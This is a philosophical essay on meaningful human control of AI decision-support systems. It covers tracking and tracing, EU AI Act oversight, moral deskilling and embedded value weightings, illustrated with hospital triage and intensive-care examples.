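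Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what these operators lack with an idea from the philosophy of free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that the kind of control that makes people morally responsible for their actions is "guidance control", which sets two conditions on the process that leads a person to act. Guidance control does not require a special human power to escape ordinary causes, so it suits decisions that people share with machines.

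The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an act, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise that he ought to help someone in the street, yet be unable to act on that reason because he cannot leave the house.

The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those decisions. Victims of brainwashing may act sensibly, but the process behind their actions is not theirs. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and is responsible for the result.

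Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individuals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to processes that may involve many people and devices.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is their version of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since nobody's reasons can guide a system that gets those facts wrong.

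The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. We can test a machine the same way, by asking what it would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A record of right answers on familiar cases therefore does not show that a system is tracking.

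A system that works with probabilities can track human reasons without being perfect, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. Tracking also does not require tractability, since a system may respond to all the right reasons while its users have no idea how its advice came about.

Tracing is the version of ownership. Like meta-task responsibility, it looks back to an earlier choice: a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. With autonomous systems the earlier choice may be somebody else's. The condition is that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system meets both of these requirements:

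- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

The point is partly to prevent harm. Someone who knows the system's limits and expects to be held responsible for them is able and motivated to step in before anything goes wrong.

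Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but meeting them does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They think both conditions hold in this case. The weapon's behavior reflects what the commander wants and the bad reasons behind it, and the commander is clearly to blame.

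### A hospital triage adviser

Suppose a hospital installs a decision-support system in its emergency department. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms and vital signs. The system proposes a level of urgency from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), and the nurse confirms or changes it. The hospital's board has decided that patients in the greatest medical need go first, and that severe pain counts as medical need.

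To find out whether the adviser tracks, the hospital can take an invented patient, a man with chest pain at level 3, and change one thing at a time:

1. Change a relevant fact. If his blood pressure falls sharply, he should move to a more urgent level.
2. Change an irrelevant fact. If he came by taxi instead of by ambulance, his level should stay the same.
3. Change the reason. If the board decides that severe pain should count for more, and engineers adjust the adviser, patients in severe pain should move up.

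An adviser that behaves this way over a wide range of patients passes. Another adviser might learn from old records in which the sickest patients usually came by ambulance. It would treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency and be right most of the time, but it could put a woman having a heart attack at level 4 because her husband drove her to the hospital. This is the same mistake as that of the program that relied on the snow.

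An adviser can also fail when all its facts are right. If its developers trained it to predict which patients the hospital will admit to a ward, it will give low priority to a man in agony from a kidney stone who will probably go home that evening. It cannot give weight to his pain as such, whatever the board decides about pain.

To check for tracing, the hospital must look at people. Suppose the consultant in charge of the department helped to choose the adviser, knows that the developers tested it only on adults, and accepts that parents could rightly blame her if a child waited too long because of it. She therefore sends children to a separate desk where nurses work without it. This satisfies tracing, and her precaution also helps with tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend changing a system's surroundings in this way, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes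 so that they never meet cyclists.

The hospital fails the tracing condition if some people know the adviser's limits and others accept responsibility, but nobody does both. The developers may know that the adviser is unreliable for children but assume that the hospital will deal with it. The consultant may accept that she is responsible but believe, after a sales presentation, that the adviser works for all ages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do.

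### Whose reasons, and which kind?

The board, the consultant, the nurse and the patient may all want different things from the system. The 2018 definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so a system can meet it while disregarding its operator's reasons, provided it responds sufficiently to those of designers, policymakers or legislators. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise counts the will of designers, legislators and decision-makers. This is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, not one driver's interpretation of them. But people who accept the theory can still disagree about whether a particular system is under control if they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

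In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order human reasons from "proximal", meaning simple and close in time to the action, to more "distal". A car might steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, or because she wants an early night so that she can do her job well tomorrow. The first reason is proximal and the others are more distal. They think a system should respond to both kinds. In the hospital, the nurse's wish to get one patient seen quickly would be proximal, and the board's policy of treating the greatest need first would be distal.

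Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that intentions and plans are not strictly reasons. He thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

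The difference between motivating and normative reasons could matter a good deal in triage. A nurse may want a regular visitor to wait because she believes he is exaggerating his stomach pain to get drugs, when he actually has appendicitis. A system that tracked her motivating reasons would recommend that he wait, while one that tracked normative reasons would recommend seeing him sooner.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory of responsibility it is based on does. A drug addict has plenty of motivating reasons, including an irresistible desire for the drug, but she lacks the ability to act on her good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would have full control of herself. This argument is convincing, but it is in tension with the verdict on the commander. If the unlawful attack had no good reason behind it,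 the weapon responded only to the commander's motives and would seem to fail the tracking condition.

His interpretation is also difficult to put into practice, because designers cannot consult normative reasons directly. They have to rely on some group's beliefs about what counts as a good reason, so an adviser built to track normative reasons may in practice reflect the beliefs of the board or the developers. The designers would at least know that these beliefs can be mistaken and need correcting.

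Veluwenkamp then objects to using tracking to decide who is responsible, which several of its supporters do. On their view, if a car responds fully to its driver's intentions, the driver is fully responsible for what it does. But according to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. A patient's bleeding then gives the engineer as much reason as the nurse to want him treated, so the adviser's response to it cannot show which of them is in control.

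Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would tie the theory to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then only set a standard for how a system must behave, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

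This is the neatest solution, but it relies heavily on tracing. Tracing requires at least one suitable person, and if the consultant, the chief developer and the nurse all qualify, it provides no way to divide the responsibility among them. The nurse's protection also depends entirely on tracing, because an adviser can track normative reasons well without her opinion.

### Making the conditions usable

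An engineer building an adviser needs more specific instructions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties and illustrates them with self-driving cars and software that scores video job interviews. The right-hand column applies them to the triage adviser.

| Property | What it requires | In the triage adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to work, and keep it inside those limits | It handles adults in the emergency department and never ranks them by the cost of treatment |
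| Compatible representations | People and system have matching models of the task and of each other's abilities and limits | "Urgent" means the same to both, and the nurse knows that the adviser cannot see the patient |
| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | A nurse who may change a level has the time, training and information to know when she should |
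| Explicit links | People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible, and others can find the decisions behind any outcome | A log shows who set the weight given to pain, and that person knew what it would do to waiting times |

The property of ability and authority matters most to users. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. Her authority exceeds her ability because she has not engaged with the assessment. Similarly, the Dutch benefits officials could clear a family but could not see why the system had flagged it.

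Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for explicit links is stricter than the original tracing condition. The 2018 condition required only that someone be in a position to understand, which might cover a consultant who had the manual but had never opened it. The newer demand requires people to be aware of their responsibility when they decide.

The moral limits of a system are the hardest part to build. An engineer can program a system to reject patients under 16, but not to recognise every situation in which using it would be wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that these limits will stay blurred, partly because people disagree about them. They leave people to decide when a system should depart from its limits and whether to use one at all.

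*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine principles from work on weapons, vehicles and healthcare. Besides tracking and tracing, they include involving a broad range of stakeholders, building in backups and continuing to evaluate a system once it is in use. The framework maps who can influence a system and how, with the user and the machine at the centre, designers and trainers further out, and regulators and society beyond them.

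Under the framework, control can also improve over time. A nurse may learn from experience which patients the adviser misjudges, or the hospital may send her on a course. The adviser may learn from new cases, or its developers may update it. So the organisation has to maintain the nurse's competence as well as the software.

Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing. Somebody still has to define the relevant reasons for each system and show that it responds to them, and the framework does not explain how. He also reports that nobody has developed an explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare, because a support system always has a clear human controller. That explanation is not reassuring, since the theory began with the observation that a human controller may control very little.

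In the Delft dissertation *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) doubts that tracing should depend on what people knew or felt. Designers cannot foresee everything people will do with a technology, so they can often plead ignorance. Users may be ignorant because of the system itself. For example, someone who relies on a search program sees only the documents it returns and may not know that better ones exist. A sense of responsibility is no better as a test, because designers who did not feel responsible would then not count as responsible.

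Kuilman draws instead on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. On the resulting view, people are responsible for harm to the extent that they influence the social processes behind it, benefit from them and have the power to change them. The exception is intentional misuse by others, though a company that does nothing about the misuse also becomes responsible. Responsibility for harm involving the triage adviser would therefore fall on the company that sells it, and probably on the board. The nurse has little power to change the adviser and gains nothing from its sale.

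This approach is fairer to users than blaming whoever used the system last, and it helps in deciding how to divide responsibility among several people. But a nurse can escape blame without having made any judgment of her own.

### The nurse who approves everything

Suppose the adviser tracks the board's reasons perfectly, those reasons are good, and the consultant understands the adviser and answers for it. The waiting room is full, and the nurse approves every proposed level without reading it. The adviser still appears to meet both conditions, tracking and tracing, but if a woman asks why her father has to wait, the nurse can say only that the computer put him at level 4.

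The case shows what changed when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended guidance control from a person to an organisation. Fischer and Ravizza required one person to respond to reasons and to own the process by which she did so. In this hospital the board supplies the reasons, the adviser responds to them and the consultant takes responsibility, so the hospital has every part of guidance control even though the nurse has none. This does not refute Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because they did not set out to protect the operator's moral autonomy.

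In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system without tracing to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. The nurse's approvals respond to the board's reasons in much the same way.

A defender of the theory could reply that the adviser is only part of the system, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in what has to respond to reasons. The adviser cannot monitor the waiting room, but if a man at level 4 turns grey, an attentive nurse will move him up. If the nurse instead approves everything unread, the nurse and the adviser together would fail to track the relevant reasons, however good the adviser is on its own.

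That is a good reason to want attentive nurses in most real hospitals, but on this argument the nurse's judgement matters only because it catches mistakes. If the hospital installed cameras and the adviser could detect the grey man too, the argument would no longer apply, even though the nurse would still have no reasons of her own.

The better reply draws on what tracing requires of users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven keep the meta-task responsibility that van den Hoven gave users in 1998, and apply it to a pilot whose plane has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but there are exceptions, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding their own system. The pilot must therefore check before the flight, or have someone else check, that the cockpit allows for these exceptions. Designers must not make this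 check unduly difficult, and if they or the inspectors fail in their part, responsibility may trace back to them.

By the same reasoning, the nurse should find out before her shift which patients the adviser tends to misjudge and whether she will have time to look at them. If she won't have time, she should report it, and the board must answer for having too few nurses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to study whether people are able and motivated to do their part in practice. A hospital that studied this would find that its nurse approves everything without reading it. The ability and authority property would then require the hospital to give her the means to judge or stop treating her as the person who decides.

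This reply saves much of the view, but it relies more on the spirit of tracing than on its definition. The definition requires only one suitable person, and the consultant is enough. The nurse could also meet both requirements herself and still not use her own judgment. She might know the adviser's limits thoroughly, accept that people will blame her for its mistakes, and approve everything anyway. Like the person who tosses a coin, she would be responsible for deciding that way. Similarly, tracing can identify the earlier choice that makes a drunk driver blameworthy, even though her judgment was impaired when she drove.

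A nurse who approves the adviser's proposals because forty people are waiting is not acting on her own judgement that the adviser should be followed. She would be acting on such a judgement if the department's nurses had found that the adviser did better than they did for patients with chest pain, and had agreed to accept its proposals for those patients. Doctors who agree in advance to follow an alarm act on their own judgement in the same way.

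The theory could protect users if it applied guidance control to whoever formally decides. The nurse would have to be able to recognise a strong reason against a proposed level and act on it, and she would have to understand and endorse how she and the adviser reach decisions. The hospital could test her responsiveness with a training exercise that includes some invented patients with obviously wrong levels. Experiments would be needed to find out whether users generally catch wrong advice. These requirements go beyond the 2018 conditions but stay close to Fischer and Ravizza.

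The drawback of this requirement is that if the adviser tracks the relevant human reasons perfectly, a nurse who thinks for herself can only slow decisions down or make them worse. A supporter of meaningful human control might therefore accept that the nurse has no moral autonomy here and say that the consultant and the board decide. That would be a respectable position, provided the hospital said so openly and took her name off the decisions.

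### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches control from the side of the person watching the system. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, which predates the amendments of 2026, the abilities that overseers need include these:

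- to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output

The oversight duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The date for a triage adviser would depend on which annex covers it. In its annotated text of Article 14, the European Commission adds that oversight should be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

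The ability to understand a system resembles the first half of tracing. But Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use, so a developer's understanding would not satisfy it. In that respect it protects users better than the 2018 conditions do. It also requires that overseers be able to doubt the system, which tracing does not mention. But none of the four abilities resembles tracking. An overseer could understand, doubt and override a system that ranked patients for reasons nobody in the hospital accepted.

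Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law focuses too much on providers, the companies that supply the systems. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness is difficult to enforce, and bias also comes from a system's design and the context of its use. A provider could train the triage nurse well and warn her on every screen about trusting the adviser too much, but it could not shorten her queue.

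Having the four abilities also does not oblige her to use them. A nurse who can understand, doubt and override the adviser may still approve every recommendation without reading it, even though the provider has done its part. To judge for herself, she would have to look at the patient and form a view that she could explain to his daughter.

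## The view that users must keep their expertise

Users of a decision-support system could lose their moral autonomy even if the system never overrules them, because judging for oneself takes skill, and people lose skills they do not use. A nurse who has approved a system's proposals for five years may no longer know what to look for in a patient. This could happen even if she has the final say and the system explains its proposals clearly.

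### Vallor's argument about moral deskilling

Moral deskilling happens when people lose the ability to judge moral situations because they lack practice. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor had already made the argument about soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). Sociologists used the word "deskilling" for what happened to machinists when factories bought automatic machine tools. Vallor asks whether something similar could happen to people's ability to tell right from wrong at work.

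By moral skill she means practical knowledge. An honest person, for example, knows whom to tell the truth, when and how. Someone can have this skill and still behave badly, so it isn't the same as virtue, but a person who lacks it will often do wrong with the best intentions. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Acting well takes moral skill as well as good intentions. (This is a claim about what morality requires.)
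2. People acquire and keep the skill only by practising it repeatedly. (Empirical.)
3. A particular system takes over the decisions on which they used to practise. (Empirical, and the answer differs between workplaces.)
4. They do not get enough practice elsewhere. (Empirical, and mostly left unstated.)
5. So experienced users gradually lose the skill and new ones never acquire it.
6. That is a loss even if the system decides as well as they did. (A value judgement.)

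Vallor bases step 2 on Aristotle and on theories of expertise. According to the summary of her 2015 paper in *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd 2023), people also need models to learn from, some motivation, and the mental and emotional resources to learn. She is cautious about step 3, calling it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills anyone, and notes that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Hardly anyone has tested the argument. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling.

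Vallor's example closest to decision support is an algorithm from West Point, the US military academy, that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets. It tends to choose mid-level lieutenants over top commanders, and its developers suggest that it may do better than human analysts. Vallor asks what moral skill an officer would still exercise if the army came to rely on such rankings. Perhaps the officer would only have to make sure the message reached the next person intact.

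She also asks where the people who supervise such systems would come from. A supervisor fit to overrule a decision must have made many decisions of that kind, got some of them wrong and had an expert correct them. If the system makes all those decisions, the next generation of supervisors has no way to learn. Charles Ess calls this "no-skilling", as opposed to deskilling, in which people lose an ability they once had.

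Gradual loss of expertise is hard for users to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, and even efficient, while repeated delegation erodes the skill. A doctor does nothing wrong by accepting a good recommendation on a busy afternoon, but her skill may erode if she does so every afternoon.

Step 6 is the most open to dispute. Vallor thinks it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand, even if machines could make all the ones people wanted, and she considers the loss of moral skill far worse. An article on nursing, *From data to meaning*, gives the example of Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. Guidelines are not software, but Vallor agrees that decision trees and legal templates can deskill people too. The value of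 moral skill, like the dignity of a doctor's judgement, could hardly justify many avoidable deaths. Vallor accepts that a fall in civilian deaths would have to count in any moral assessment of automated weapons.

For decision support, though, the argument does not need step 6. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) separates the practical worry about deskilling, that people will be unable to achieve some goal, from the worry that they will lose a skill whose exercise is valuable in itself. The practical worry is enough here. A hospital that leaves the final decision to a doctor relies on her to catch bad advice and explain the treatment to the family, and she needs the skill for both.

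### Whether moral skill carries over

Hovd disputes step 4. In 2015 Vallor wrote that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. Hovd thinks this wrongly separates military virtue from ordinary virtue. He uses the example of one of Vallor's own models, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson grew up in a family that denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd argues that this upbringing could have prepared him for that day as much as his military experience did.

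He also argues that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so their training must build on moral skills they already have. He adds that if people could learn to judge conduct in war only from war itself, civilians would have no basis for overseeing an army.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that each profession has its own morality that only its members can learn. They do less to show that users of decision support can lose their expertise and keep their moral judgement. Hovd grants that a decent person in an unfamiliar setting may need new practical skills to understand what is going on. In medicine, those skills are a large part of moral judgement. A kind and honest doctor who can no longer tell how much suffering a treatment will cause cannot give proper weight to a patient's wish to avoid it. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on clinical AI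 in Africa, notes that writers on medical ethics have long held that clinical decisions require moral discernment about the particular patient. So a doctor could remain kind and honest after years of automated advice but become less able to apply those qualities on the ward.

### Autonomy within one field

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill or expertise. A radiologist could lose this autonomy in reading scans and remain just as autonomous in her marriage, her politics and the rest of her work.

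On this view, users must keep two abilities. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in their field. Authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences about the field that are genuinely their own. Both matter for moral autonomy, since a doctor needs competence to understand her options, and she needs values of her own to choose for her own reasons.

Even a competent user can misjudge a particular case, because AI systems rarely show when they are failing. Buijsman and colleagues contrast them with tools whose failures are easier to notice. A damaged shovel looks damaged and feels wrong in the hand. A radiologist running an MRI scanner pauses the scan when she sees that the patient has stopped holding his breath, because she knows the image will be inaccurate. Skilled users work fluently until something like this happens, and then they stop and examine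 the tool. With an AI system, they usually get no such signal. For example, a program that mistakes huskies in the snow for wolves may do so with high confidence.

Users lack a basis for metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, and feel sure when they should feel doubt. Knowing that a system is right nine times out of ten does not help them recognise the one time it is wrong, so they trust it too much or too little.

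Competence can also decline over the years. Buijsman and colleagues collect cases from several professions:

- In finance, professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Auditors who had worked mainly with audit support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience.
- In medicine, doctors became less confident in their own ability to diagnose after relying on AI systems.
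- In education, students who reviewed each other's work gave concrete and relevant suggestions while an AI tool prompted them. When researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the student case shows dependence more than loss of skill, because nobody followed the students over time. The evidence from finance professionals is self-reported. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that researchers also dispute whether experienced doctors have lost measurable skill in colonoscopy. But lower confidence matters whether or not skill declines, since a doctor who doubts herself will hesitate to reject advice even when she is right.

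### Values that change unnoticed

The other component can erode without any loss of competence. Philosophers have mostly asked whether people act on the values they hold at the time. A manager who wants to treat all 250 applicants for a job fairly, but cuts the list with biased software, does not act on that value. Buijsman and colleagues focus more on how people come to hold their values. They propose that a change in a person's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits who she is.

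People who hold this view rely mainly on two experiments. Vicente and Matute gave some participants biased AI assistance in classifying medical images. Those participants made more errors of the kind the AI made, and kept making them after the assistance was removed. Jakesch and colleagues had people write posts on whether social media is good for society, with a writing assistant that favoured one side. The participants tended to argue for that side, and also leaned towards it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it went against it.

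The image experiment is weak evidence about values because its participants learned a mistake, which is a failure of competence. The writing experiment is more relevant, but a shift in opinion about social media after one session is very different from a change in a doctor's idea of a good death. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that such shifts accumulate in users.

Their test for authenticity is also hard to apply. Medical students often absorb attitudes from senior doctors, mostly without noticing, and few people would call those attitudes inauthentic. The participants in the writing experiment could presumably have become aware of the bias if somebody had pointed it out, so "in principle" they pass. A stricter test might require that the person has a realistic chance of noticing the change and that she would accept it if she did. Students can at least compare one senior doctor with another,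 but staff can't make that kind of comparison if their hospital uses the same system on every ward.

### Three design patterns on one ward

Suppose a system advises a doctor whether to move elderly patients with severe pneumonia to intensive care. Intensive care may save a frail man's life, but he may spend weeks on a ventilator and never live at home again. The developers trained the system to maximise survival. When the doctor opens a patient's file, she sees "transfer" or "do not transfer" and clicks to agree or disagree.

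All the problems that Buijsman and colleagues describe could arise here. The clinician gets no warning when a case is beyond what the system can handle reliably, and she stops estimating for herself how a patient will do. After a few years, she may have come to think of survival as the only thing at stake, without ever deciding to.

**A specified role for the system.** Buijsman and colleagues think the trouble starts when a person and a system do the same task and the person's main job is to correct the system. They cite a study of consultants whose problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. They recommend giving people a complete task of their own. In one Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The trial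 found more cancers with less work than the standard arrangement of two radiologists. They also mention cars that nudge the steering wheel and the pedal while the driver keeps driving, which reportedly does not slow drivers' reactions. (Their reference for that result is a book of moral philosophy, evidently by mistake.)

On the ward, the system could stop making recommendations and only estimate the patient's chances of survival with and without intensive care. The doctor would examine him, ask what he most wants to avoid, and write down a provisional decision before looking at the estimate. That way, she would practise making the whole judgement with every patient. Vallor suggests a similar approach for soldiers, in which AI points out morally relevant features of a battlefield and leaves the decision to them.

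The screening trial is a less useful model than it looks. The radiologist keeps her skill because she gets no advice, so the arrangement is no longer decision support. The ward's design also has a drawback, because writing down a decision first takes time that a doctor with thirty patients may not have.

The role a system plays also depends on the organisation that uses it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. If a hospital questioned its doctors only when they departed from a system's estimate, they would soon stop departing from it.

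A defeater, in philosophy, is information that undermines a reason for believing something. Buijsman and colleagues want systems to give users two kinds of defeater. The first is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case, such as a warning that the patient differs greatly from those in its training data. The second is evidence for a different conclusion. For instance, NarxCare may count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a supporting program could highlight prescriptions from vets.

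For a man of 94 with a rare muscle disease, the ward's screen could show a warning that the training data contained almost nobody like him. It could also show a note that he told his family doctor he never wanted to go on a ventilator again. The warning gives the doctor a reason to distrust the estimate, but the note would matter even if the estimate were exactly right.

A defeater does not explain how the system reached its output, so designers can add one to a system that nobody fully understands. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for its benefits is still lacking. If there were too many warnings, users would presumably dismiss them without reading, as people do with cookie consent requests, and no program can warn of a failure that its designers haven't thought of. The doctor also needs enough skill to know what to do once she doubts the output.

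To support reflective practice, Buijsman and colleagues recommend different measures for skills and values. For skills, they recommend regular work without the system, like the refresher training that pilots and doctors already do. For values, they recommend "positive friction", meaning deliberate obstacles in an interface that make people stop and think. They would also like systems to adapt to each user's values.

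The ward could hold a monthly meeting at which doctors decide some old cases without the estimates and compare their reasons. The system could also show each doctor how her decisions have changed. If she sent four in ten of her patients over 85 to intensive care three years ago and now sends seven in ten, she can ask why. Treatment may have improved, or she may have stopped asking patients what they want. Once she has seen the change, she can endorse it or reverse it.

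*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes a structured activity of this kind for people who oversee AI. Its three pilot studies reported more engagement and better moral reasoning among participants. The pilots mainly tested whether the method is feasible, and better reasoning in a session does not guarantee better decisions at work.

Vallor doubts that war games and simulators have enough moral gravity to produce real virtue. If she is right, discussing an old case in a meeting room has the same limit, because nobody's life depends on the answer. That is a reason to rely more on the first pattern, which gives the doctor practice on patients she is treating.

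### Why transparency is not enough

Van den Hoven's requirements would let users see the grounds for advice and give them time to weigh it. A ward could meet all of these requirements, and its doctors could still lose their skills. Even if the system truthfully lists its reasons for every recommendation in plain language, and the doctor understands them each time, she may be like a student who can follow the worked solutions in a mathematics textbook but cannot solve the next problem alone. A very clear explanation might even make this worse, because it saves her the effort of working out an answer.

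Her ability to check the advice would decline as well. An explanation lists what the system took into account, but noticing what is missing takes skill. The system might correctly cite a man's age, oxygen level and kidney function. A doctor used to making these decisions would also ask whether he could still walk to the shops a month ago, but one who had only ever read explanations might not think of it. *Deskilling dilemma* similarly argues that clinicians who rely too much on AI may be less prepared to recognise when its suggestions conflict with a patient's values.

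Transparency isn't strictly necessary for keeping skill either. The radiologist in the screening trial would stay as good at reading scans if the AI were completely opaque. But her skill wouldn't help her judge the AI's output, so a user who has to act on advice needs both a way to check it and the skill to do so. Van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility could cover this by giving doctors a duty to keep in practice and requiring the hospital to give them the time.

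### Which skills users may let go

People have always given up skills, often with good results. Most adults are worse at mental arithmetic than they would be without calculators, and this rarely matters. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in passages from *The Age of De-Skilling* that Bownds (2025) reproduces, recalls the example that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others who depend on one another. Hardwig made a similar point about knowledge. If users had to keep every skill that a system could replace, there would be little point in having the system.

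Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant. But AI systems are far less reliable than calculators, and their serious failures are harder to spot. Children also learn arithmetic before they get a calculator, because it gives them a general sense of numbers. A nurse can forget long division, for example, as long as she sees at once that a dose ten times the usual one must be wrong.

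Another reply is that people need moral judgement to decide which skills to give up. Wood and Rebera (2026) develop a version of this reply in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, although they are defending delegation. They treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and stress deplete. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may do well to let a system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think clearly about the rest. They add that the sound decision is sometimes to take a nap. The commander needs judgement that no rule can replace, both to choose what to hand over and to admit that she has reached her limit.

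Wood and Rebera are concerned with how much judgement the commander has left today, whereas deskilling affects how much she will have in five years. These concerns can conflict, because a commander who always hands over the same decision will be rested but out of practice at making it. Their argument also shows only that somebody must keep moral judgement. A hospital could let a committee decide which tasks its doctors delegate. But the committee's members would have to know what those tasks involve, and if every doctor relied on the system for intensive care decisions, within a generation nobody on the committee would have made one unaided.

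A more important difference between moral judgement and arithmetic is that only people who can still make moral judgements can tell whether a system's moral advice is good. People who have stopped doing sums can still check a calculator, for instance against another one. There is no comparable check on the decision to put a frail man on a ventilator. If he survives, that may support the system's prediction, but it does not show that the weeks in intensive care were worth it to him.

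This suggests that the doctor on the ward could probably leave survival estimates to the system, since the hospital can compare them with what happened to patients. She should still find out what each patient wants and weigh it against the odds herself. Handing over even the estimates is doubtful, because the hospital learns that one was bad only after the patient has died or left, so it would be wise to keep some doctors who can still make them.

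## The view that the system must leave room for the user's values

A skilled doctor who can check every estimate on her screen may still disagree with the system's recommendation, because the estimates do not determine how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one. If the designers have already made that judgement and nobody tells her, her decision rests partly on their values. People who hold the fourth view want systems to leave such judgements to the user, or at least to disclose them.

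### How a correct ranking carries values

Suppose a woman with cancer can have an intensive treatment or a mild one, and everyone agrees on the likely effects of each. A system that ranks the two has to combine survival and quality of life into a single score. A simple way to do this is to multiply each outcome by a weight and add the results.

| | Intensive treatment | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|
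| Chance of surviving five years | 80% | 50% |
| Quality of life in those years (0 to 100) | 40 | 80 |
| Score if survival counts for 70% and quality of life for 30% | 68 | 59 |
| Score if survival counts for 30% and quality of life for 70% | 52 | 71 |

With the first weighting, the intensive treatment scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 and ranks first. With the second, the mild treatment ranks first by a wide margin, although the medical facts are the same. The ranking flips when survival counts for four sevenths of the score, or about 57%. No clinical trial could show whether this woman gives survival more or less weight than that.

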